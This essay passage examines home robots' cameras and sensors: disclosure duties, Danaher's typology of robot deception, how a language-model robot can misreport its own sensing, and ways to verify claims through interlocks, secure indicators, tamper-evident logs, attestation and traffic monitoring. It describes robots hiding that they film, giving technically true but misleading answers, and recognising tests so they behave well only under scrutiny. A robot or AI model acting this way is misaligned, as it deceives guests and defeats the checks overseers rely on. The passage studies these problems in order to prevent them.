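The second objection is that forgetting about being observed can be a relief. Flo, one of the students in the French flat, once left for a week to get away from the sensors. Deliberately reminding him of the sensors would be a poor way to respect his choices. An owner may have bought a robot so that she could stop thinking about housework, and she won't want it to make her think about cameras instead.

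Someone who wants to forget her robot's cameras should be able to turn off routine reminders. But she usually wants this only while the cameras' use stays the same. She may be happy to forget a camera that only guides the robot around the sofa and still want to know when a stranger starts looking through it. She could choose in advance which events may interrupt her. Those choices would be better evidence of what she wants than her silence after six months, which could equally come from resignation.

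She can't make the same choice for her guests, so residents and visitors need separate settings, even though the owner controls both.

Forgetting about observation is also harmless where none takes place. If the robot never enters the bathroom, no one needs to think about its cameras there.

### Do reminders chill behaviour?

The third objection starts from the first premise, that people hold back when they feel observed. If that is true, reminders will make them hold back more. A family that had forgotten about the robot argued and sang freely until the robot announced that it was saving video.

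The objection is right about some people. The announcement took away the family's freedom of not knowing. Whether an announcement makes people more guarded overall depends on how guarded they were before. An owner who worries about operators all week may be on her guard for all 21 hours, and a reliable signal would cut that to 50 minutes. An owner who has completely forgotten about them would go from no guarded minutes to 50. A sign that nobody is watching can free people as much as a warning inhibits them, but only if the sign is trustworthy.

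The second owner does lose some freedom when she is told about the operator, but that freedom rested on her mistaken belief that no one was watching. Keeping quiet would protect only her feeling of being unobserved, since someone saw her during those 50 minutes either way. If the maker thinks her unguarded evenings are worth protecting, it can shorten the sessions, hold them when she is out, or process more of the data in the flat.

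The objection is strongest where people can do nothing with the information. The maid in Jordan who felt that she was acting for the camera did not need an hourly reminder that it was there. She already knew, she couldn't refuse, and each reminder would have added to the strain. A duty to remind people in her position would help little unless they also had a room without a camera or a time when the employer turned the camera off. So the argument supports continuing disclosure only to people who can act on it, and limits on the sensing itself for those who can't.

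### Six candidate duties

People need to be able to find out what a robot is doing when it matters to them, and to be told about changes they couldn't have guessed. These needs don't justify a robot that constantly talks about its cameras, but they do suggest six duties, which differ a good deal in legal standing.

| Duty | Required by law | Recommended by regulators | Only argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
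| A state that anyone can read at any time | In part: South Korea, for businesses filming in public; Germany, for cameras that could pass as everyday objects | A clear signal while recording | Showing all five sensing states |
| Notice of changes | In the EU, before a controller uses data for a new purpose | Warnings that stay up to date | Notice each time a remote operator joins |
| Notice to newcomers | In the EU, from any controller, at the moment of collection | Wearers telling people nearby | Notice from owners who use the robot privately |
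| A true answer on request | In the EU, from a controller, normally within a month | | A true answer on the spot, from the robot |
| No sensing in agreed places | In certain places, such as some courtrooms | Switching off in sensitive places | Agreed rooms and times at home |
| Occasional reminders to residents | | Considering whether and how often to remind users | Reminders that residents can set for themselves |

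The duty to show a state at any time has industry support. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, says bystanders must be able to tell "at any time" when a device is recording pictures or sound, and reports that 82% of Germans think it important for smart glasses to show this clearly. Neither Bitkom nor the regulators ask for more than a recording signal, which would cover only some of the five sensing states.

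The law requires a maker to tell people before it uses old footage for a new purpose, but it largely doesn't require notice at the moment when observation changes. If an operator joins at noon on Tuesday, for example, the maker has probably met its duty by listing its staff among the recipients in a notice that the owner accepted months ago. The argument from premises reverses these priorities, because the operator's arrival is the change that would make someone cover up.

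The duty to inform newcomers can go unmet. The maker may owe a guest information at the door but isn't there to give it, and the owner who lets her in may owe her nothing under the household exemption. The EDPB says companies should build the notice into the device. A robot could greet an unfamiliar person with one sentence about what it senses and where she can read the rest, which would resemble the layered notice that the Court allowed in the bodycam case.

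A guest in the EU can ask a robot's maker whether it holds data about her, and Article 15 of the GDPR entitles her to an answer, normally within a month. By then she has gone home, and the company may ask her for proof of identity before it searches its video for her face. An accurate answer from the robot at the door would be more useful to her, but no law described here clearly requires the robot to give one.

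Lawmakers are most willing to restrict where devices can be used. Oslo has barred camera glasses from its schools, Hamburg has proposed a ban on public transport and in swimming pools, and the Norwegian government plans to ask parliament for a temporary ban in certain public places while experts draft permanent rules, according to 何. These measures all concern glasses outside the home, but the no-go zones that 1X has promised could serve the same purpose inside it if the household and its guests can agree on them. A zone around the guest room would protect a visitor as well in the sixth month as in the first week, because it doesn't depend on anyone remembering that the robot can see.

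## What the agent says and shows about its own sensing

A guest may ask the robot, "Are you recording me?" She will probably expect a true answer from a machine that talks, as she would from a friend holding a phone. The robot can mislead her by lying, by answering too narrowly or by getting the facts wrong. It can also mislead her before she asks, by looking as if it isn't watching.

### Three kinds of robot deception

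The philosopher John Danaher (2020), in *Robot Betrayal*, says that a robot deceives when it gives a signal, such as a remark or a gesture, that goes against what people normally expect of such signals, usually because it is false or misleading. The signal must also serve some further purpose, either the robot's or someone else's, such as its maker's. He classifies deception by what the signal is about.

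| Kind of deception | What the robot misrepresents | An example involving sensing |
|---|---|---|
| External state | Something in the world outside it | Telling a guest that the camera in the hall is a smoke alarm |
| Superficial state | A capacity or state that it lacks | Following her with eyes that can't see |
| Hidden state | A capacity or state that it has | Filming her while it appears not to look |

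Danaher thinks the ordinary rules about lying cover external state deception. He doesn't think most superficial state deception is deception. We can't look into other people's minds, so we judge their feelings by their behaviour. He argues we should judge robots the same way if their behaviour is rich and consistent enough. His main opponent is Sherry Turkle, who holds that "simulated feeling is never feeling".

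A robot's behaviour is a poor guide to what it senses. Danaher says that painted eyes shouldn't convince anyone that a robot can see, and suggests checking, for instance by asking it to describe your clothes. If it gets the colour of your jumper right, it has a working camera, but a robot that says it can't tell may still be filming you.

*Perception Is All You Need* (Kadem, 2026) proposes a cardboard robot that costs less than a dollar and has no sensors. Its pupils sit at the bottom of hollow sockets, and because the brain expects faces to bulge outwards, the eyes should seem to follow anyone who walks past. A child who thinks this robot is watching is mistaken, but loses no privacy. Hidden state deception, in which a robot conceals that it can sense, is more harmful because a person who wrongly believes she is unobserved may undress in front of it.

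### Eyes that look away

Danaher's main example of hidden state deception comes from *Averting Robot Eyes* (Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues, 2017). A robot turns its eyes, which may be only painted on, away from someone while a hidden camera keeps filming her.

Kaminski and colleagues treat this as a problem of "boundary management". Grossman (2018) explains in *Block that metaphor* that people can't protect themselves against abilities they don't know a robot has, such as sensing heat through walls. Kaminski and colleagues also expect data privacy problems, because robots move around collecting information, and social problems, because people may confide in a machine that behaves like a person. One of their five design principles, "honest anthropomorphism", is that a robot's humanlike features should not mislead people about what it is doing.

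Leong and Selinger (2019), in *Robot Eyes Wide Shut*, classify the ways designers can break this principle and call such breaches dishonest anthropomorphism. According to Danaher, they share Berzuk and colleagues' worry that people respond automatically to humanlike features. Leong and Selinger want robots to signal clearly what they are doing and how they differ from humans.

Danaher objects to treating hidden and superficial state deception as the same thing, and for sensing he has a point. A maker could put real cameras in a robot's eyes, so that its gaze was no longer fake, and still leave another camera running in its chest. A better design would let the eyes close only when every camera is off, which would keep gaze and eyelids useful as signals.

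When Leong and Selinger presented a draft at a conference in 2018, one suggestion was to focus on abuse instead of dishonesty. All design steers people to some extent, and existing law already bans unfair and deceptive practices. A focus on abuse would cover a company that hides a camera on purpose, but not an animator who makes the robot glance away because staring seems rude, without considering that its fisheye lens still has the guest in view.

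### Why concealment can be betrayal

Danaher's argument that hidden state deception is a form of betrayal relies on the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin and thick relations. Thin relations, such as that between the buyer and seller of a kettle, carry limited obligations. Thick relations, such as friendship and family, rest on a shared history and a sense of belonging, and they carry duties of loyalty. Betrayal gives the person betrayed good reason to reconsider what a thick relation meant, and it typically involves a third party.

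Danaher argues that some robots enter thick relations with their users, either because companies sell them as companions or because they share people's lives for long enough. Such a robot betrays its user if it secretly films her for its maker. A good purpose might justify breaking a contract fairly easily, but it takes more to justify breaking a duty of loyalty. The maker can't claim that loyalty, since it is an outsider to the relation between the robot and its user.

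One objection is that nobody can have a thick relation with a machine that feels nothing. Danaher thinks a robot's outward behaviour can be enough, but anyone who sides with Turkle will probably reject that view and the betrayal argument that depends on it. He also mentions a way to avoid the dispute, which is for the law to impose duties of loyalty on robots or the companies behind them, similar to those it already imposes on lawyers and trustees.

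Neither version is much help to a guest who met the robot an hour ago. Danaher expects a loyal robot to deceive outsiders sometimes on its user's behalf, so loyalty to the owner could even harm the guest. An owner who wanted to check on her cleaner might tell the robot to say its cameras were off. Guests and cleaners need a robot that is honest with everyone in range, so the maker shouldn't let the owner change what the robot says about its sensing.

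### How people judge a robot that films in secret

In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) asked 498 people online to judge Danaher's three kinds of deception. Each person read one short story. In the first, a robot looks after Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's and asks when her husband will be home. He died about three years ago, but the robot tells her he will be home soon. In the second, a robot working in a shop complains that carrying a couch will leave it sore, so a colleague tells it to stop and asks another worker to help. In the third, Alex rents a holiday home with a robot housekeeper that records video as it cleans, including while Alex is there, without Alex's knowledge.

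| Story | Kind of deception | Approval (−100 to 100) | Deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Called it deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie to Maria | External state | 22.7 | 62.4 | 93 of 169 (55%) |
| Pretended soreness | Superficial state | −39.3 | 60.4 | 92 of 166 (55%) |
| Secret filming | Hidden state | −74.6 | 78.3 | 117 of 161 (73%) |

People judged the secret filming the most deceptive and approved of it least. Of the 161 who read that story, 58 said nothing could justify it, and 38 offered a common justification, such as catching burglars or checking the quality of the cleaning.

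Danaher says we should always ask whose motives a robot's signals serve. He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the play in which one man courts a woman with another man's words. Rosero and colleagues asked participants whether anyone besides the robot had been deceptive in the story. Of the 161 participants, 111 named the owner or manager of the house, 16 named the robot's programmer or creator, and only 32 named nobody. In each of the other two stories, at least three-quarters named nobody besides the robot.

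Each kind of deception appeared in only one story, so the ratings can't separate how much people minded the concealment from how much they minded the filming. A fourth story in which the robot tells Alex that it is filming would help. The housekeeper simply says nothing, without looking away or denying anything, and most people still called that deceptive. They would presumably judge a robot that answered "no" more harshly, but the study didn't include one.

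### How a language model can be wrong without lying

A robot that holds conversations is likely to get its words from a language model, a program that generates text by predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on the text it learned from, the maker's instructions and the conversation so far. A separate program, the camera driver, runs the camera. Unless an engineer connects the two, the model has no information about what the camera is doing, but it can still give a confident answer when asked about it.

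An agent's statements about its own sensing can be wrong in several ways. A model that learned from conversations with text-only chatbots may say that it has no camera. If its instructions describe the robot as respecting privacy, it may turn that into "I never record anyone". The instructions may also be out of date, for instance if an update has since made the robot store video.

If the model receives the camera's pictures, it can correctly tell the guest that it sees her. But the pictures don't show whether another program is saving them or whether an employee is watching the same feed. And if the model runs on the company's servers, the robot is wrong to tell her that nothing leaves the flat, because it has already sent her question to those servers.

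An honest mistake of this kind serves no further purpose, so under Danaher's definition the robot has not deceived the guest, though the effect on her is the same. The maker's position changes once it knows about the mistake. If testers report that the robot wrongly denies being watched, and the company sells it anyway because the denial reassures buyers, the false answer now serves a purpose.

### Answering from the sensor state

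The facts in a robot's statements about its own sensing should come from the parts of the robot that do the sensing, and the language model should be used, at most, for the wording.

1. The software recognises that someone is asking about sensing. People may say "Is this thing on?" or "Can anyone see me?", so it should treat doubtful cases as questions about sensing.
2. It reads the current state of the cameras, microphones, storage, network connection and remote-operator service, and notes the time of each reading.
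3. It builds the answer from those readings. Fixed sentences with gaps to fill are the safest. If the language model does the wording, another program can compare its sentence with the readings before the robot speaks.
4. It says what it doesn't know. If the operator service fails to respond, the robot says that it can't tell whether anyone is watching.
5. It corrects itself when the state changes. A guest who hears at seven that nobody is watching will still rely on that at half past, so the robot must tell her if an operator joins in between.

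These readings cover only the robot itself, and much of what matters to a guest happens elsewhere. Rosero and colleagues recount a case, reported by MIT Technology Review in 2022, in which robot vacuum cleaners that iRobot was using to test new software photographed people at home, including young children and people on the toilet. Contractors labelled the pictures for use as training data, and some ended up in social media groups. iRobot said the people had agreed to the collection. A vacuum cleaner that truthfully announced "I am sending pictures to iRobot" would not have warned those people about the contractors or the leak.

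A robot can only repeat what the company says on such matters, and it should make that clear: "The company says it deletes video after 30 days. I can't check that." The company's statements may also be unclear. *It's like a pet... but my pet doesn't collect data about me* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of eight robot companies' terms of use that found inconsistencies in how they explained their privacy policies. The robot's readings could also be false if someone has tampered with its software, and only a check from outside the robot can establish whether that has happened.

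A full answer can also reveal someone else's private information. Li and colleagues gave households an imagined scene in which Anna, while dictating a to-do list, asks a passing robot to remind her about balloons for Emma's surprise party. If Emma then asks what the robot has stored that day, a full answer would spoil the surprise. After sessions with 15 households, the researchers recommend that people have access only to stored data that are relevant to them. A robot could follow a similar rule when it speaks, telling anyone what its sensors are doing now but discussing what it has stored only with the people concerned.

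### A test that nobody seems to have published

No published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare what home robots or speakers say about their own sensing with what they are doing at that moment. Such a test would be fairly simple. Researchers would put the device into each of the five sensing states, ask about it in many ways, and compare the answers with the true state. They could also ask about data handling and compare those answers with the company's policy and the owner's settings.

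They should report the results for each state separately, because an overall score could be badly misleading. If an operator is watching for 4% of the time the robot works, a robot that always says "nobody is watching" is right 96% of the time but wrong whenever the operator is watching, which is when the answer matters.

The formula for an unlit recording light also applies when a robot denies that someone is watching. If the robot always says no, the guest learns nothing by asking, and the chance that someone is watching stays at 4%. If it says no only 5% of the time when someone is watching, and never says yes when no one is, a denial lowers that chance to 0.2%. To show that a robot's rate of wrong denials is below about 5%, researchers would need about 60 trials in which someone is watching and the robot never denies it.

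### One question, three answers

Suppose a company employee is watching and listening through the robot at eight on Friday evening to help it load the dishwasher. The robot is not saving video, and it has no information about whether the company is. The guest asks, "Are you recording me?"

| Version | The robot's answer | What the guest concludes |
|---|---|---|
| True and complete | "I'm not saving video, but someone from the company is watching and listening through me until about half past eight. I don't know whether the company keeps a copy." | A stranger can see and hear her |
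| True but misleading | "No, I'm not saving any video." | She is unobserved |
| False | "No, nobody can see you." | She is unobserved |

The misleading answer and the false one have the same effect on the guest, who may change her top in the kitchen after hearing either. The main difference is that the company can defend every word of the misleading one. Danaher mentions a related trick called paltering, or distracting someone with an irrelevant truth. Here the truth is relevant and answers the literal question. It misleads because people expect a helpful speaker to mention anything important that they obviously want to know, and a guest who asks about recording wants to know whether anyone can see her.

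An engineer could easily produce the misleading answer by accident. If the software treats "recording" as "storing" and checks only the storage system, it will give this answer whenever an operator is watching but the robot isn't saving video. The second step of the remedy therefore has to include every sensing state, whatever word the guest uses.

The robot's answer can be complete without including facts that wouldn't change what the guest does, such as that its wheels contain sensors. The complete answer in the table takes about twelve seconds to say, which is bearable when someone has asked for it.

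### When a person is behind the robot

1X's stated practice on remote operators is mostly about the owner's permission. The owner schedules the operators' sessions, which the company calls Expert Mode, and can choose which difficult chores they do, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. Bernt Børnich, the chief executive, presents privacy as a sliding scale, with the robot working better the more data the owner gives up. "If we don't have your data, we can't improve the product," he has said. When friends visit, the data the owner gives up includes pictures of them.

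Reports differ on how much an operator sees. Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for NEO Home Robot as Teleoperation Raises Privacy Questions* reports that operators will see people blurred. In another account, 1X offers face blurring only to people who would rather not be seen. Automatic blurring protects a guest even if she knows nothing about it, but if she has to ask for it, an operator will see her face unless someone tells her about the operator first. When someone asks "Can they see my face?", the robot should check the current setting and answer from that, not repeat the company's promise.

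Guests also can't tell from the robot's behaviour whether a person is steering it. 1X has not said which chores NEO will do by itself at launch and which may need human help, according to OODA Loop's *1x neo household robot set to launch by the end of 2026*. A robot folding shirts may be running on software alone, or a stranger may be looking around the room through it. The Robot Report argues that if 1X relies on remote operation, the company will have to be upfront about when it is happening. None of the promises above commits 1X to telling anyone except the owner.

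During an operator's session, Danaher's Cyrano question has a literal answer, because the operator controls the robot's movements and may also supply its words. If the guest asks whether anyone is watching, the operator hears her and knows that he is. He may not know whether the company is saving the session, so his screen should show him the same readings the robot would use. The company should forbid him to answer in character. If he lets the robot reply in its own voice that it is only a machine, he is concealing himself, even if that is true of the hardware.

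The Robot Report also recommends that companies protect operators' anonymity, which is reasonable for people who work in strangers' homes all day. The robot can do this by calling the operator "a company employee" and giving a number the guest can quote in a complaint.

Li and colleagues faced the same choice in their own study, where a researcher in the room controlled the robot. Researchers often use this method, known as Wizard of Oz, without telling participants. Li and colleagues told the households about it early in each session, and the households still tried out their ideas with the robot.

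## How a claim about sensing can be checked

The guest has asked whether anyone is watching, and the robot has said no. It would give the same answer if a hacker had altered its software, or if its maker preferred to hide the operators. To check the answer, she needs evidence that doesn't come from that software.

### Four claims

"It isn't recording you" can mean that the sensor is off, that nothing is stored, that nothing is sent, or that software doesn't work out anything further from the data, such as who a guest is or whether she has been crying.

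| Claim | Evidence that could establish it | Who could gather it |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor is off | An opaque lid over the lens, or a measured break in the sensor's power supply | Anyone, for the lid; an engineer, for the circuit |
| Nothing is stored | The contents of every memory chip and server that could hold the data, or proof that the software discards them | A laboratory with the maker's help |
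| Nothing is sent | A record of all traffic over Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and mobile networks | The owner, for her own Wi-Fi; a laboratory, for the rest |
| Nothing further is inferred | The programs that handle the data, on the device and on the company's servers | The maker, or an auditor with legal access |

Proof that a camera is off also settles the other three claims for as long as it stays off, because the camera captures nothing new to store, send or analyse. The proof doesn't cover data the robot already has. For example, a robot that covers its camera at ten may still upload footage of the dinner party at midnight. While a robot is navigating by camera, the camera has to be on, so guests have to rely on the other three claims, which are harder to check.

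Proof that the robot is sending nothing would also show that no remote operator is watching, although the robot could still store video and send it later. Even if it stores and sends nothing, the robot could still make inferences about the guest. Its software could detect that the guest is upset, make the robot speak more softly, and then discard the pictures.

One video in a company's archive is enough to disprove the claim that nothing is stored, but an investigator who finds none has shown only that there is none in the places she searched.

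### Circuits and power supplies

A hardware interlock is a circuit that prevents a sensor from working unless its indicator is on or its shutter is open. Apple's *Hardware microphone disconnect* describes a similar safeguard in recent MacBooks, which disables the microphone when the lid is closed. Most models do this through hardware alone. Even software with full control of the operating system cannot turn the microphone back on while the lid is closed. Apple leaves the camera connected because the closed lid blocks its view completely.

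The owner can see that the lid is shut, but she can't see that the microphone is disconnected. She relies on Apple, or on an engineer who has opened a laptop and measured the circuit, to confirm that closing the lid disconnects it. The disconnect also does nothing while the lid is open. A robot's dock could have something similar, such as a hood that disconnects the microphones when lowered, but this would not help while the robot is working.

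An interlock that prevents a camera from running unless its light is on would make an unlit light proof that the camera is off. But people have bypassed some webcam lights that were once thought to be hard-wired, so somebody still has to test a light that is labeled "hard-wired."

Cutting the power is simpler. Chandrasekaran, Banerjee and colleagues tested two devices in 24 households: PowerCut, which disconnects a smart speaker from its power supply, and Obfuscator, which jams the microphones to stop them from recording usable sound. A speaker without power can't record, but it has to restart before it can be used again. Jamming avoids the restart, though some speech may still get through, depending on the microphone and the direction of the jamming sound. Neither method transfers easily to a humanoid. A humanoid has a battery, so its sensors keep running when the charger is unplugged, and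 cutting all its power while it is standing might make it fall. It would need a switch that disconnects the sensors but leaves the motors enough power to sit down.

Candid Mic, the solar-powered microphone in a hinged case, lets the user see the break in the circuit. In *Powering for Privacy*, Do, Arora and colleagues (2023) compared it with an Amazon Echo Dot by asking 16 people with privacy concerns how confident they were that each device could not hear them when muted. The median rating was 5 for Candid Mic and 2.5 for the Echo Dot, and 14 of the 16 rated Candid Mic higher.

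The working prototype was too delicate for people to handle freely, so the researchers staged its performance for the test. A hidden microphone picked up the participants' voices, and when the case was open, a researcher behind a one-way mirror passed their requests to Alexa. One participant suspected that the indicator might run on a circuit unrelated to the microphone, in which case "it could be false". This suspicion was correct for the device on the table, where a concealed battery powered the indicator. The researchers told everyone the truth afterwards.

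The experiment is good evidence that people trust a visible break in a circuit. It also shows, presumably by accident, that their trust proves little about whether a mute function works, because most participants were confident in one that depended on a researcher choosing not to pass on their words.

Several participants said they would distrust any microphone from a company they didn't trust, even after inspecting it. Do and colleagues therefore propose a separation of interests, in which independent companies make the microphones and the speakers have no sensors of their own. The orange dot on an iPhone works on a similar principle, since Apple has little reason to hide what another company's app is doing, but the dot is much weaker evidence about Apple itself. A robot's cameras could likewise come from an outside supplier and have shutters that the robot's software can't open. The supplier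 would not be very independent, though, if it depended on one robot maker for most of its orders.

### Indicators that malware cannot switch off

A light that ordinary software controls is only as reliable as that software. Engineers can instead have the light controlled by a small program isolated from the operating system, so that a hacker who takes over the device still can't suppress the signal.

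In *Viola*, Mirzamohammadi and Amiri Sani (2016) built sensor indicators for phones. One version blinked a light whenever the microphone was in use, and another made the phone vibrate whenever the camera was in use. They proved mathematically that the software enforces these rules. *SeCloak* (2018) uses isolation to turn off cameras, microphones and radios instead of signaling their use. A secure kernel, a minimal core program that runs beside Android, controls the switch.

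Apple now sells a laptop with an indicator of this kind, the MacBook Neo, which draws its camera light on the screen. According to Apple's *Mac on-screen camera indicator light*, the design combines system software with dedicated parts of the chip to defend against untrusted software, even software that controls the core of the operating system. The developer Guilherme Rambo, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Apple Exclaves and the Secure Design of the MacBook Neo’s On-Screen Camera* (2026), explains that the indicator runs in a separate protected environment and goes directly to the screen hardware. He calls it "almost as secure as the hardware indicator light" and says that the microphone's indicator has the same protection.

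These designs protect the owner from hackers and badly behaved apps, but not from the maker, who writes the isolated program. Outsiders may also struggle to examine that program. heise online's *MacBook Neo* notes that Apple had not publicly documented the protected areas of the chip that the indicator reportedly uses.

TidBITS's *What’s New in Apple’s Platform Security Guide* concedes that a company's own security guide can't refute someone who thinks the company is lying. It replies that researchers and hackers examine Apple's products so constantly that a lie would come out. That argument is fairly good for a popular laptop but poor for a $20,000 humanoid that few researchers have handled, at least until many more people own one.

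A robot maker that copied the MacBook's indicator would also have to change what triggers it, because the robot's camera is on throughout every chore. The isolated program would have to control the routes that carry pictures to the robot's storage, the network and an operator's headset, and signal when any of them opens.

### Logs and signed statements

An indicator helps only someone who is there to see it, while a log lets an auditor check later what the sensors did. However, whoever misused the camera may also be able to edit the log.

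Mirzamohammadi, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Ditio*, designed a log that reveals such editing.

1. The owner starts logging. The device proves its identity to a trusted server with a secret key tied to its hardware, and the two agree on a key for the session.
2. A layer beneath the operating system intercepts the commands that control the camera or microphone and notes them with the time. On the Nexus 5 phone, one control setting is enough to tell whether the camera is on.
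3. An isolated part of the chip encrypts the log and adds a code calculated from its contents and the session key. If anyone changes the log without the key, the code no longer matches.
4. The auditor has the server check and decrypt the log, then uses a program to compare it with a rule, such as "the microphone stays off between six and eight".

The system barely slowed the devices, though heavy use of the Nexus 5's camera took up to 17% more power. It also lets an auditor detect several ways of cheating. The auditor can tell if someone stopped logging early, and a sudden loss of power shows up in the log as a start-up with no shutdown before it. If someone deletes the log or refuses to hand it over, the auditor can treat the missing log as a violation.

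Ditio can't detect a second device hidden in the room, or an extra microphone soldered into the first one. The maker installs the logging layer, so the auditor has to trust the maker. Sound may also reach a sensor that nobody thought to log. Mirzamohammadi and colleagues cite research in which a phone's gyroscope, which measures rotation, picked up enough vibration for software to recognise some speech, though not accurately. They suggest restricting the gyroscope as well, but a humanoid presumably needs its gyroscopes to stay upright.

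Ditio's main example of a third party is the host of a confidential meeting who wants to check the guests' phones. In the flat, the guest is the one checking, so she would need the owner to start the log before the visit and share it afterwards, even though it would also reveal when the owner uses her own cameras. On a robot that navigates by camera, a log of camera activity would show only that the robot had been working. Entries for storage, uploads and operator connections would be useful, but Ditio wasn't built to record them.

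Attestation gives a checker a signed statement from the robot about which software it is running. As the robot starts up, a protected part of its chip calculates a fingerprint of each program. The checker sends a random number, and the chip signs the fingerprints together with that number, using a key that never leaves the chip. The random number proves that the reply is not a copy of an old one. The checker then compares the fingerprints with those of a version that somebody has examined.

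Attestation might prove to the guest that the robot is running version 4.2 of its software, but if nobody outside the company has studied that version, she still doesn't know whether it saves video. She would also have to match the reply's certificate to a serial number on the casing to confirm that the reply came from the robot in front of her. The robot's statement doesn't cover the company's servers.

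Attestation is more valuable when the software gives a strong guarantee. *Hey Kimya, Is My Smart Speaker Spying on Me?* (De Vaere and Perrig, 2023) proposes protecting sensor data through isolation and "amnesia", without changing the hardware. If independent experts confirmed that such software retains nothing from the audio it processes, and attestation confirmed that a particular speaker was running it, a checker would have evidence that the speaker was storing nothing. Few other methods can provide such evidence without access to every memory chip.

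### Measurements from outside

An outside detector can check whether a microphone is on without the device's cooperation. In 2022 Ramesh and colleagues described TickTock, a probe that does this for laptops. A digital microphone needs a regular electrical pulse, called a clock signal, to work. The wiring leaks a little of this signal as radio waves, which the probe picks up when someone holds it against the right part of the case. It worked on 27 of the 30 laptops they tried, but on only 21 of 40 other devices, which included phones, tablets and smart speakers.

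TickTock, which probes for a microphone's clock signal, is a good way to test a mute button, because a microphone that is really off produces no such signal. It can't show what happens to the sound once the microphone is on. On a robot that is always listening for its owner, it would only confirm that the microphone is on, which everyone already knows. A working robot's motors might also mask the signal.

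An investigator can check whether a device is sending data by watching its network traffic. Encryption hides the content of the traffic but not its amount or timing. For smart speakers, Do and colleagues mention LeakyPick, which looks for unexpected streaming, and another system that detects when a speaker has activated by mistake.

Large transfers are therefore much easier to detect than small ones. A robot that streams video to an operator for 50 minutes at two megabits per second sends 750 megabytes, which should stand out on a home network. A transcript of an hour's conversation, at 150 words a minute and six bytes a word, is about 54 kilobytes, smaller than many photographs. A note that a visitor came at nine needs only a few bytes and could easily pass for a routine status message.

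Even a large transfer can be ambiguous. If the robot's AI runs on the company's servers, the robot may send video out of the flat all afternoon, and someone who can't decrypt it may not be able to tell whether only software is receiving it or an employee is watching too. The robot could also wait until night to send its data, or use a mobile connection that bypasses the home router. An investigator can rule out a mobile connection by putting the robot in a room that blocks radio signals, but can't do this in a guest's bedroom.

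### Hamburg's teardown

A regulator can combine several of these methods. The Hamburg data protection authority investigated the Ray-Ban Meta glasses with a team of its specialists in social networks, technical data protection and AI law, according to Reuter. The team took the frame apart, monitored the companion app's traffic on a Google phone, examined the app's stored data and asked Meta for the records it held. PPC Land describes the team's findings.

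| Where they looked | What they found | What remained unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Memory chip in the frame | No accessible contacts, and standard adapters could not read it | What the glasses themselves store |
| Traffic between the app and Meta | Mostly encrypted, except for a diagnostic channel that sent the device model, software versions and a lasting identifier | What the app sends in the encrypted traffic |
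| The app's database | Tables with names that suggest face recognition, all empty | Whether Meta recognises faces elsewhere, or will in future |
| Records supplied by Meta | The data Meta makes available on request | Whether Meta holds anything else |

The investigators got their best results by provoking the device and watching its response, which encryption does not prevent. They tested the light in different conditions. They also found that the wake phrase worked almost only when the wearer spoke it. False activations were rare and came from similar-sounding words such as "metamorphosis".

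They also learned a good deal about storage from the app, without reading the chip. Deleting the chat history left the same requests in a separate voice log in another menu. Withdrawing permission to store voice recordings stopped new ones but didn't delete the old ones. A wearer who had done either might sincerely but wrongly tell a friend that nothing was stored.

Face recognition shows how quickly a finding can go out of date. Nicolaus reports that the empty tables surprised the authority, which concluded that the basic structures for face recognition were in place but found no evidence that the feature was running. In June 2026, however, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the magazine WIRED had reported that users could trigger face recognition software to identify people the glasses had encountered before. Meta changed the software later that month. According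 to PPC Land, the two investigations probably tested different versions. If so, both were right, and anyone who read only one would have been wrong about the glasses for part of the year.

In this careful investigation, a public authority with a laboratory ran tests from autumn 2025 into 2026 but couldn't establish what the glasses store or most of what the app sends. More skilful work on the chip might have recovered some of the data, but the evidence about inference is mostly on Meta's servers, which an investigator needs legal powers to access. The GDPR allows data protection authorities to demand access to a company's premises and equipment, though the Irish authority would normally take the lead for a company with its European headquarters in Ireland.

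### How much a dark light or a clean test proves

Suppose a light comes on for only 70% of a device's sensing, and never when the device isn't sensing. Before looking, the guest thinks that sensing is as likely as not. If she looks carefully and the light is dark, the chance that the device is sensing is

0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5) = 0.15 / 0.65 = 23%

A light that is off therefore cuts the chance by about half. If she notices only a quarter of the lights that come on, roughly as in the webcam experiments, the chance is still 45% when she sees no light.

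Looking at the light again helps only if it fails at random. If the light had a separate 70% chance of being lit at each glance while the device was sensing, seeing it dark twice would reduce the chance of sensing to 8%. But the light on the second-generation Meta glasses stays dark whenever the wearer asks the AI about the scene, so someone who looks ten times during such a request will see it dark every time.

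Testing can also miss a rare fault. Suppose a robot misreports its sensing state 1% of the time, and a laboratory checks it at random moments. The chance that n independent checks all miss the fault is 0.99ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of catching it, the laboratory needs 0.99ⁿ to be at most 0.05, which takes 299 checks.

| Share of checks in which the robot misreports | Checks needed for a 95% chance of catching it |
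|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

At one check a day, 299 checks take nearly ten months, and an update during that time could make the earlier ones irrelevant. A laboratory could instead do ten checks in each of 30 homes. It also has to know the true state of the sensors during every check, for instance from its own meter on the camera's power line. Comparing the robot's light with its log would miss any fault that affects both.

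The figures also hold only if the robot behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. If a robot recognised nine out of ten checks and reported truthfully in those, the laboratory would see its 1% rate as 0.1% and would need 2,995 checks. If it recognised every check and reported truthfully each time, the laboratory would find no false reports however many checks it ran.

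A robot can report its sensing accurately in tests but not in homes, even if its maker didn't intend this. For example, it might misreport only when it loses its connection to the operator service, which never happens on a laboratory's reliable network. Testers can reduce the risk by buying robots from ordinary stock and testing them in lived-in homes at times the software can't predict. For physical barriers, inspecting the hardware avoids the problem, because a closed lid blocks the camera whether or not the software has detected a test.

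### Who would check a home robot

The maker can run the most thorough checks, since it has the circuit diagrams, source code and servers, but it also has the most to lose from a bad result. Independent laboratories can test the robot's behaviour and, if the maker cooperates, its design. Data protection authorities can demand information but have many other products to investigate. Security researchers often find what others miss, though they choose their own targets. The owner can watch her network and report anything odd.

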